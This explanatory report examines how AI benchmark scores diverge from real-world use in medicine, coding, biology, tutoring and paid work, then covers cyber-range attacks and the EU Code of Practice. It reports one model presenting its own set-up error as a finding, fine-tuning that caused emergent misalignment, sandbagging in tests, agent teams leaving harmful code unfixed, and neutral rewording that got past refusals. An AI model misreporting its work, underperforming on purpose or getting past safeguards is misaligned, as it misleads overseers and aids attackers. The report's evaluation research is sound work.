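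The most useful evidence comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which studied an assistant at Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. In an early version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. The version in the main study, built on GPT-4o, checked visits in the background and alerted clinicians to possible errors. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant than among those without it. GPT-4o was also one of the models that failed to help the public in Bean's trial. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that there is no single gap between GPT-4o's test scores and its usefulness in medicine.

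### What newer medical systems show

Newer models answer medical questions better, but they still make the errors that matter most. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers and was the most consistent when asked again. But all three models sometimes treated urgent cases as less urgent than they were, missed warning signs and made major safety errors, especially in acute cases. The researchers do not think the results show that patients could safely use the models without supervision. The study tested only the models' answers, not whether patients would ask such clear questions or follow the advice.

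Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE had done well in simulated consultations before it was tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at an academic medical centre. Clinicians watched every conversation live and never had to stop one under the safety criteria set in advance. Patients were highly satisfied. In these respects, AMIE did about as well in the clinic as the simulations had suggested.

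The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that AMIE made patients better off. There were no stops in 100 conversations, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be up to about 3%, or as many as 1,500 stops a year in a hospital with 50,000 such conversations.

Google also ran a randomised comparison with people preparing for their own appointments. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports the results of the study, which was offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. Some participants used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others used one of two agents that led them through preparation steps. Clinicians rated all three systems similarly high for medical safety, but judged the agents' conversations more complete and better suited to each patient. People who used the agents also more often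 felt prepared and confident about what to ask.

A test of medical safety alone would not have detected this advantage. But the participants answered the survey right after the conversation, so the study does not show whether their appointments went better. An experiment with programmers showed that people's impressions of an AI tool can be badly wrong.

### Code that passes the tests

Software should be an easier case, since a computer can check the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes the project's automated tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved more than 60% of them.

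METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how tools built on such models affected programmers' work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the study of 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, including bugs to fix and features to add, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

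Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time and, after finishing, still believed it had saved them 20%. A survey of these developers would therefore have wrongly suggested that AI saved time.

The projects were large and old, the developers knew them very well, and much of what reviewers expected from new code was not written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they spent time reading and correcting even the ones they accepted. Randomising tasks within each developer's own list removes differences between fast and slow programmers, but it does not show how AI affects beginners, or experts starting a new project in an unfamiliar language. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could be very small.

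METR tried to repeat its 2025 experiment with later tools. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that developers from the first study now completed tasks about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparison was also unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that the 2025 result is out of date.

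The trials measured time, so they do not explain why a high benchmark score did not lead to faster work. METR examined one likely reason in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 code changes that AI agents had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

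Maintainers do not always agree, and they would have rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted. METR therefore measured the AI's acceptance rate relative to the human one. After this adjustment, the AI's rate was still about 24 percentage points below its benchmark score. Some rejected changes broke other parts of the code, and others worked but did not meet the project's standards.

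This is close to a direct measurement of the gap, because the same code received both scores. It covers only three projects and agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The figure also describes only first drafts, because the agents couldn't respond to reviewers' comments as human contributors can. If they could revise their work, many of the rejected changes might be accepted.

### Novices in a laboratory

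In biology, developers and governments care about the gap because a model that can answer hard laboratory questions might help an untrained person do dangerous work. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), a set of questions about practical problems in virology, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helped people with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks represented the main steps of producing a virus from genetic material. Half the novices, chosen at random, could use language models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. The team registered its plan in advance, and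 the investigators did not know who was in which group.

In the trial, 5.2% of the people with language models (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without (five people). With so few successes, the trial could not have reliably detected even a doubling of such a low success rate, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

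The results for separate steps are more informative. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In a pooled analysis of the tasks, a language model made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The middle of that range is a modest benefit, but a developer who must rule out serious harm has to consider the upper end.

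The trial supports only the conclusion that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It does not establish what people with some training could do with the same models, or what novices could do with the much stronger models of 2026. A test score alone cannot answer these questions, because the score was already high when the measured benefit was small.

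### AI tutors in schools and universities

Three trials reported in 2026 show how much the effects of similar products can vary between settings. For eight weeks in Sierra Leone, teachers led pupils in using a tutor built on Google's Gemini. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. A gain that size would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The stronger pupils gained most.

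*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students seldom used the tutor, and gains were small and similar to those from the site without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

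All three results are consistent with AI tutors working when a teacher directs them and failing otherwise. However, the trials cannot isolate the teacher's role because they also differ in country, age, subject, product and measure of success. Final grades depend on how instructors mark as well as on what students learn. The Tennessee result is the easiest to explain, since a tutor can do little for students who do not open it.

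These trials compared students with and without a tutor, so they don't measure the gap between a tutor's test scores and its effect. But the effects ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative, while a benchmark of how well a model explains fractions would give the model the same score in every school. A developer who expects schools to use its model would need to know who decides when students use it and what they would otherwise have done.

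### Recent models and paid work

Most of the models in these studies are now old, but much newer ones still fall well short of professional standards on complete projects. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the AI's finished work with a paid professional's, and the main score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

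The best score on the index was 2.5% at its launch in October 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported July 2026 scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's first place on Artificial Analysis's field indices was a good guide to its rank on freelance work, but not to whether it could replace a freelancer, since its work would have disappointed a client about five times out of six.

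Even a capable model is likely to score this low when finished work is held to a strict standard. Suppose a project has ten requirements and the model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per requirement, the figure rises to about 90%. Real errors are rarely independent, but the calculation shows how a small improvement on each part of a job can greatly increase the share of jobs a client would accept. Today's low acceptance rates may therefore rise quickly.

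Epoch AI graded models on partial success in a test based on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

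*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied an average of 65% of the items on the checklists that Epoch applies to its employees' work. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model scored 100% on it, and staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work that the models produced. The models may have satisfied the easier items, so a score of 65% does not mean that they are about two thirds of the way to doing the job.

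The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and had more trouble with judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. An ordinary benchmark would probably not have caught either mistake, because its makers would have set the limit themselves and had trouble grading a chart automatically.

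In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index still partly predicted how well models did on this work. In October, Fable 5.1 scored 166 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, a small difference, and the two also did about equally well on Epoch's tasks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with well-defined tasks. But employers could not tell from the index how much of a model's output someone would have to redo, which determines whether the model saves them any time.

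Epoch's test is limited to 11 tasks at one research organisation, whose staff also wrote the checklists. It may understate how useful the models are in practice, because an employee could ask for a simpler version of a cluttered chart. Hong and colleagues also removed chart-making from the test because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

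## How much do tools, instructions and computing budget change a result?

Epoch gave each model one attempt per task. An employee using the same model at work could try again, add an instruction or connect another program, and might get a much better result.

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The model calculates what text should come next from those parameters and its input, which includes the product's instructions, the user's messages, the results of tool calls and any messages from other agents. Scaffolding controls what input reaches the model and what happens to its output, and the computing budget limits how much it can write. Changing any of these can change a result even though the parameters stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the parameters. Some safeguards do too, because developers train models to refuse some requests, while other safeguards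 are filters placed around the model.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, was an early attempt to put such gains on one scale. They estimated how much more computing power a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement. For most of the techniques they surveyed, which included tool use, better prompts and scaffolding, it was more than five times as much. The models in that survey are long out of date, but recent experiments still find large effects.

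### Instructions, tools and scaffolding

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured several of these effects in simulated settings where AI agents act for different people. In one setting, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic during the morning, and each has an agent that tries to get them an appointment before a deadline. To succeed, the agent has to move a routine patient's appointment and find that patient a new one.

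Three extra instructions raised the success rate of clinic booking agents running on Claude Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%. The instructions told the agents to book a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Song and colleagues found that harmless rewording usually moved scores by only a point or two. The clinic's instructions had a much larger effect because they settled a decision the agents often got wrong. Without them, the agents tended to give urgent patients a later day instead of moving routine appointments. An evaluator may therefore underrate the model by leaving out a rule that any real clinic would have, or overrate it by writing better rules than most clinics do.

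Tools give a model information or let it act, but adding one does not always help. In another of the simulations, researchers' agents share a limited budget for running computing jobs. Letting Opus 5 agents message each other raised their result from 7% to 30% of the best possible value. In the clinic, direct messages lowered the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 81.0% to 69.5%. The clinic's agents could already coordinate through shared patient notes and the calendar. Giving a model every available tool is therefore not enough to find its best performance.

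The effect of scaffolding is clearest in a third simulation, where agents place a group food order or book a trip. One user makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In teams that completed the order or booking, the agent that placed it had nearly always been sent the request, but the scaffolding had shown the model the message in time in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues changed the scaffolding so that an agent could not check out until it had read its messages. When they reran the Opus 5 teams that had failed, 73.1% honoured the request. A test without this requirement would have made the model look less considerate than it was.

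### Computing budget, fine-tuning and safeguards

Some of that improvement came from the model's output varying from run to run, not from the new check. When the researchers reran the failed Opus 5 teams without changing anything, 45.5% succeeded. A larger computing budget can allow more attempts, as well as more reasoning and more steps within each attempt.

More attempts help most when the user can tell which one worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true success rate is 30% and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). The attacker will know when the model has broken in, but a patient who asks a chatbot the same question five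 times and gets two different answers may not know which to believe.

Fine-tuning a model on a small dataset can change its behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers chose the questions to reveal the problem, so 20% is not an estimate for everyday conversation. But a customer who fine-tunes a model can't assume that the developer's safety results still apply.

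The effect of safeguards depends on how a user words a request. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 requests for help with common hacking techniques, each in two forms. One form revealed the malicious purpose, and the other was a neutral technical question with details such as the operating system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 64% of the openly malicious requests and 93% of the neutral ones. On an existing benchmark with blunter requests, such as instructions for hacking into someone's accounts, it complied with only 8%. An evaluator using only that benchmark would have concluded that the safeguards worked well. The model dates from 2024, and an honest system administrator might ask some of the neutral questions, so a refusal would not always have been right.

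Safeguards can also depend on who is using the model. In August 2026, OpenAI released a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted cybersecurity defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had found that leading models refused their requests. A refusal rate measured on the public version would not apply to the vetted defenders.

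### Agents in groups

Developers usually test a model's safety using one agent and one user. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

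The task had two goals that no program could meet together: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

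With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 and no more than about 5 for the two weakest models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted these gaps from a test of one agent, and a good result from a team on one task would not have shown that teams were safe on the other.

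Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they did see it miss sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

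Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap between teams of agents and a single agent. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program. The study covers only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's choice as the right one, though a hospital with very little money might prefer a different balance. Still, if a hospital had approved the model after testing one agent and then used a team, it would have got a very different program.

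The agents in that study worked towards shared goals, but in the simulations by Paliskara and colleagues, each agent serves a different user, and the users compete. The table compares these teams, whose agents can message each other, with a single agent that serves all the users. The clinic figures are success rates, and the others are shares of the best achievable value.

| What the users share | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
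|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for computing jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the competition for computing jobs, larger teams were more passive. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The gap between teams and single agents exists partly because a single agent sees every user's request, while a team member starts with only one. But in many of the clinic cases that Opus 5's teams failed, the patient did not get an appointment even though some agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency. With the three extra instructions, the clinic teams did better than the single agent, so poor results are not inevitable when each user has an agent.

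Groups can fail even when each agent's choices look sensible. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could each send a request to service A, which could complete six jobs, send one to service B, which could complete two, or wait. If each agent independently picks A three times in four and B otherwise, the group completes about 7.4 jobs on average. If the agents keep those odds but all base the choice on the same random number, they all pick the same service and complete either six jobs or two, for an average of five. Each agent's own behavior is the same in both cases. The experiment found a similar difference with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini. Sharing a number barely changed how often the agents chose each service, but it markedly changed the groups' results.

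### The hardest simulated network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which has stronger security controls than its predecessors and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its last run. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

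With 12 successes in 12 runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true success rate on this network, under the same test conditions, is above about 78% (0.05^(1/12)). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result may not hold in real situations where any of these conditions differs.

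A test without safeguards measures what an attacker could do after finding a way around them or with a model that lacks them. AISI cautions that the results do not reflect performance when safeguards are on, as they are in public products. But attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in its internal evaluations, and it later found smaller gaps. Results without safeguards may therefore indicate what many attackers will soon be able to do, although AISI does not assume that open models will match the most recent jumps in performance.

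A real attacker has to avoid being caught, but AISI said its earlier ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. The security company Irregular tests evasion, or avoiding detection, separately from network attacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 59% success on one set of attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success on a range without defenders is further evidence that the model has become better at attacking, but it does not show how often a security team would detect the attacks.

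The extra access makes the result most relevant to an attacker who already has a foothold, such as a stolen password. Suppose an attacker can get the necessary access at 30% of companies, the model then always finds a route through the network, and defenders fail to stop it in 20% of those cases. The attack would succeed at 6% of companies, although the model never failed the test. An attacker who targeted 1,000 companies would still break into about 60.

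The result is still strong evidence of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, also tested without safeguards, failed every attempt on the same range, so the favourable conditions alone do not explain the newer models' success.

### From capability to real attacks

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that tests like these cannot measure risk on their own. A risk assessment has to identify a possible harm, estimate how often it will happen and estimate how bad it will be. A capability score covers the first step and some of the second. How often attackers use a model also depends on whether it lowers their costs, lets them attack more targets, is easy to use and helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it turns more people into attackers.

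Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main historical example is phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to steal passwords or money. Language models could write convincing phishing emails by late 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. Another group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Difficulty writing the emails probably hadn't been holding criminals back. They also cite an argument that some scammers deliberately make their emails implausible so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincing a model's emails are doesn't measure how useful they would be to those scammers.

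The 2024 models complied with at least 90% of the neutral hacking questions, and the best of them answered about half correctly. The evaluators judged the risk to be only moderate, because the answers mostly helped people who already had some skill use known techniques faster.

For much of 2026, events seemed to support them. Mythos Preview completed AISI's earlier range in April. In late September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not yet risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

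The NCSC attributes the growth in attacks largely to easily obtained attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools were noisy and easy to detect. Low cost, ease of use and scale mattered more than new techniques, and nobody could have predicted from benchmark scores alone when the attacks would start to increase. The reassuring verdict of early 2025 did not last. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned that more accurate open models or cheap automation could raise the risk considerably.

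The paper also discusses the objection that broad capability tests are useful as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt. That objection looks stronger now. AISI's April result came about five months before the rise that the NCSC reported, which suggests that waiting for evidence of real harm would have left organisations with less time to prepare. The timing doesn't establish that the test predicted the attacks, especially as many attackers used cheaper models than the one AISI tested.

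### The most a model can do and what it usually does

Evaluators may test a model to learn the most it could do for a determined user, or to learn what it does in ordinary use. Highest attainable performance is the best success rate that a determined user could reach in any use context. Ordinary-use performance is the reweighted score from the office assistant example, calculated over whole use contexts instead of kinds of task.

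Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do need extensive elicitation, which is the technical work of bringing out its capabilities. They look for the best instructions, tools and scaffolding, allow a large computing budget, and remove the safeguards if an attacker could. The result is still only a lower limit, because somebody else may find a better setup. Evaluators who want to measure how a model performs in ordinary use need a representative sample of contexts, including the badly written instructions and small budgets that real users have. Their estimate can be too high or too low.

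Suppose a model without safeguards succeeds in 30% of its attempts to break into a certain kind of network. The public product refuses nine out of ten such requests, and most users try only once, so about 3% of requests lead to a break-in. An attacker who removes the safeguards and makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success. A regulator who saw only the 3% figure would badly underestimate the danger. A security firm that wanted the public product for authorised tests of its clients' networks would badly overestimate its success rate if it relied on the 97% figure. A compromise test, with no safeguards and one attempt, gives 30%, which is too low for the regulator's purpose and too high for the firm's.

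Strong elicitation, which tries to get a model's best performance, can also hide failures that would occur in ordinary use. With the best instructions, Opus 5's agents handled 95.3% of the urgent patients in the simulated clinic. A real clinic that installed the agents without those instructions might get closer to 70.5%, and its patients would be worse off. Whether or not a test uses strong elicitation, a model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is not in real use.

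Decisions about releasing a dangerous model, securing its parameters or preparing for attacks depend on the best performance the model can reach. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's cybersecurity capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it strengthened its safeguards and security. Waiting for proof of what ordinary users did with the model would have defeated the purpose of these precautions. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC also responded to AISI's result by urging organisations to act.

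A hospital choosing a triage tool, or an employer deciding how many people must check a model's work, needs to know how the model performs in ordinary use. So does a government department that wants to use a model to defend its own networks, as the UK government has begun to explore in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The department's staff will use particular tools under particular rules, so they can't predict from a model's best laboratory result how many false alarms they will have to investigate.

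Some decisions need both figures, and the EU Code asks its signatories to cover both in their tests. For example, to weigh the benefit of loosening safeguards for vetted defenders against the danger, OpenAI needed to know how often the public version refused legitimate work and what a determined attacker could do with the looser version if they gained access to it.

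## What does the EU Code of Practice require?

The commitment to match a model's expected use context comes from the Code. The AI Act is less specific. Article 55(1), as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires a provider to evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or get around its safeguards. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. The article does not specify which tools, instructions or users a test should include.

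Recital 114 of the EU AI Act calls for evaluation, in particular before a model first reaches the market, and for continuous assessment afterwards, including monitoring and cooperation with other companies in the value chain. It applies whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside a product. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they don't create duties.

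### Who has to comply, and how

Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. Article 51, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, places a model in this class if it has such capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

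The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets out one way for these providers to comply. They wrote it assuming that the obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years.

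Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not conclusively prove compliance. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will review the Code at least every two years.

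A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. The amendments of July 2026 kept this rule, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* confirms. Such a provider has not promised to match expected use contexts, but it may still have to justify a test that ignores them, because the Code informs how the Commission judges the alternatives, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Compliance questions became more pressing in August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers and began to use them, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

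### What "expected use context" covers

Much of the Code's wording is open to interpretation, and its recitals call for reading it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a different commitment by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose and whether a requirement is proportionate. The same methods are useful for Appendix 3.2, where a literal reading sometimes gives an odd result.

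Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, commits Signatories to using at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating a model or being deceived by one that deliberately does badly in a test. As a minimum, Signatories have to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model (point 1) and "match the expected use context" (point 2). Realism here is meant to bring out the full range of what a model can do or tends to do in the products people will build on it. The Code doesn't require an estimate of the model's average performance, so it has no equivalent of the office assistant's reweighted score.

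The Code's examples of a "match" are "equivalent" scaffolding and tool access, so a provider need not copy a future product in every detail. If customers' agents will run commands on a computer, the test can use a different but equally capable command line. Having the model only write the commands down would not be equivalent, because it could not see an error message and try again. The Code sets no standard for how close the match must be. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) that providers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing.

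The glossary does not define "use context", but it defines "use" as use by the Signatory or by anyone else, so the term covers both customers' products and the developer's own work, such as having the model write code for its successor. Scaffolding and tools are only examples. Recital (b) of the Code adds the system's architecture, other software around the model and the computing resources available while it runs, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them.

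The Code requires less about users and their surroundings. It lists the number of users, the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of the affected environment among possible sources of systemic risk, so a Signatory has to consider them when it identifies risks. But Appendix 3.2 doesn't clearly require a Signatory to test with realistic users. The Code's list of possible methods includes studies of how much a model helps people with a task, but a Signatory may choose others. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public had trouble with medical chatbots, and a test that matched only the scaffolding and tools would have missed this.

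The Code also refers to a single "expected use context", although a general-purpose model has many. Taken literally, this might allow one composite test environment, which could hide a danger that appears in only one kind of product. But if a provider with 30 known integrations had to test each one for four kinds of risk, with and without safeguards, it would face 240 combinations (30 × 4 × 2), which is impractical and hard to reconcile with the Code's principle of proportionality. Because the integrations only have to "inform" the context, a sensible compromise is to group products that give the model similar powers and test each group. It is unclear how many groups are enough.

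### Which integrations count

An integration can count because somebody plans or considers it for the model, or because companies already use similar models in that way. In symbols:

Expected integrations = P ∪ (S ∩ K ∩ N)

The Code includes any integration "planned or considered for the model". It also includes integrations currently in use with similar models, but only if the Signatory knows about them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model.

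"Considered" is broader than "planned". It covers a product that managers have discussed but not approved, so a provider cannot delay the test by postponing the decision to build. It is unclear whether it also covers an idea from a brainstorming session, or one that the company has since dropped. The phrase sets no time horizon, although other provisions do. A Signatory's review of its risk framework has to look 12 months ahead, and its Model Report has to describe plans for developing the model over the next six months. The phrase also doesn't specify whose plans count. The Signatory's own plans clearly do, and a customer's plans probably do once the Signatory has heard of them.

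Samwald and colleagues define a similar model as one that the Signatory assumes, from the information it has, to be materially similar in capabilities, propensities (tendencies) and affordances (roughly, what its set-up allows it to do). It may be a rival's model or the Signatory's own, and it need not pose systemic risk. This definition works badly for breakthroughs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are arguably not similar in cybersecurity, since they had opposite results on AISI's hardest simulated network, but many customers would put both into the same products. On a literal reading, the requirement to look at similar models would cover fewer models just when a new model is unusually capable. An interpretation based on the Code's purpose would instead count another model as similar if people could use the new model in the same ways. The "planned or considered" wording will often solve the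 problem, since developers usually intend a new model to replace an old one in existing products.

A provider does not have to test for other models' integrations that it doesn't know about. The Code refers to what a Signatory knows, not what a careful company ought to have known, which could reward a company for not looking. Measure 3.1 limits this advantage by committing Signatories to gather relevant information from outside their own models. It suggests methods such as web searches, market analyses and incident databases, and the results have to inform the design of the tests. But none of these methods is compulsory, and the depth of the search depends on what is appropriate for the risk.

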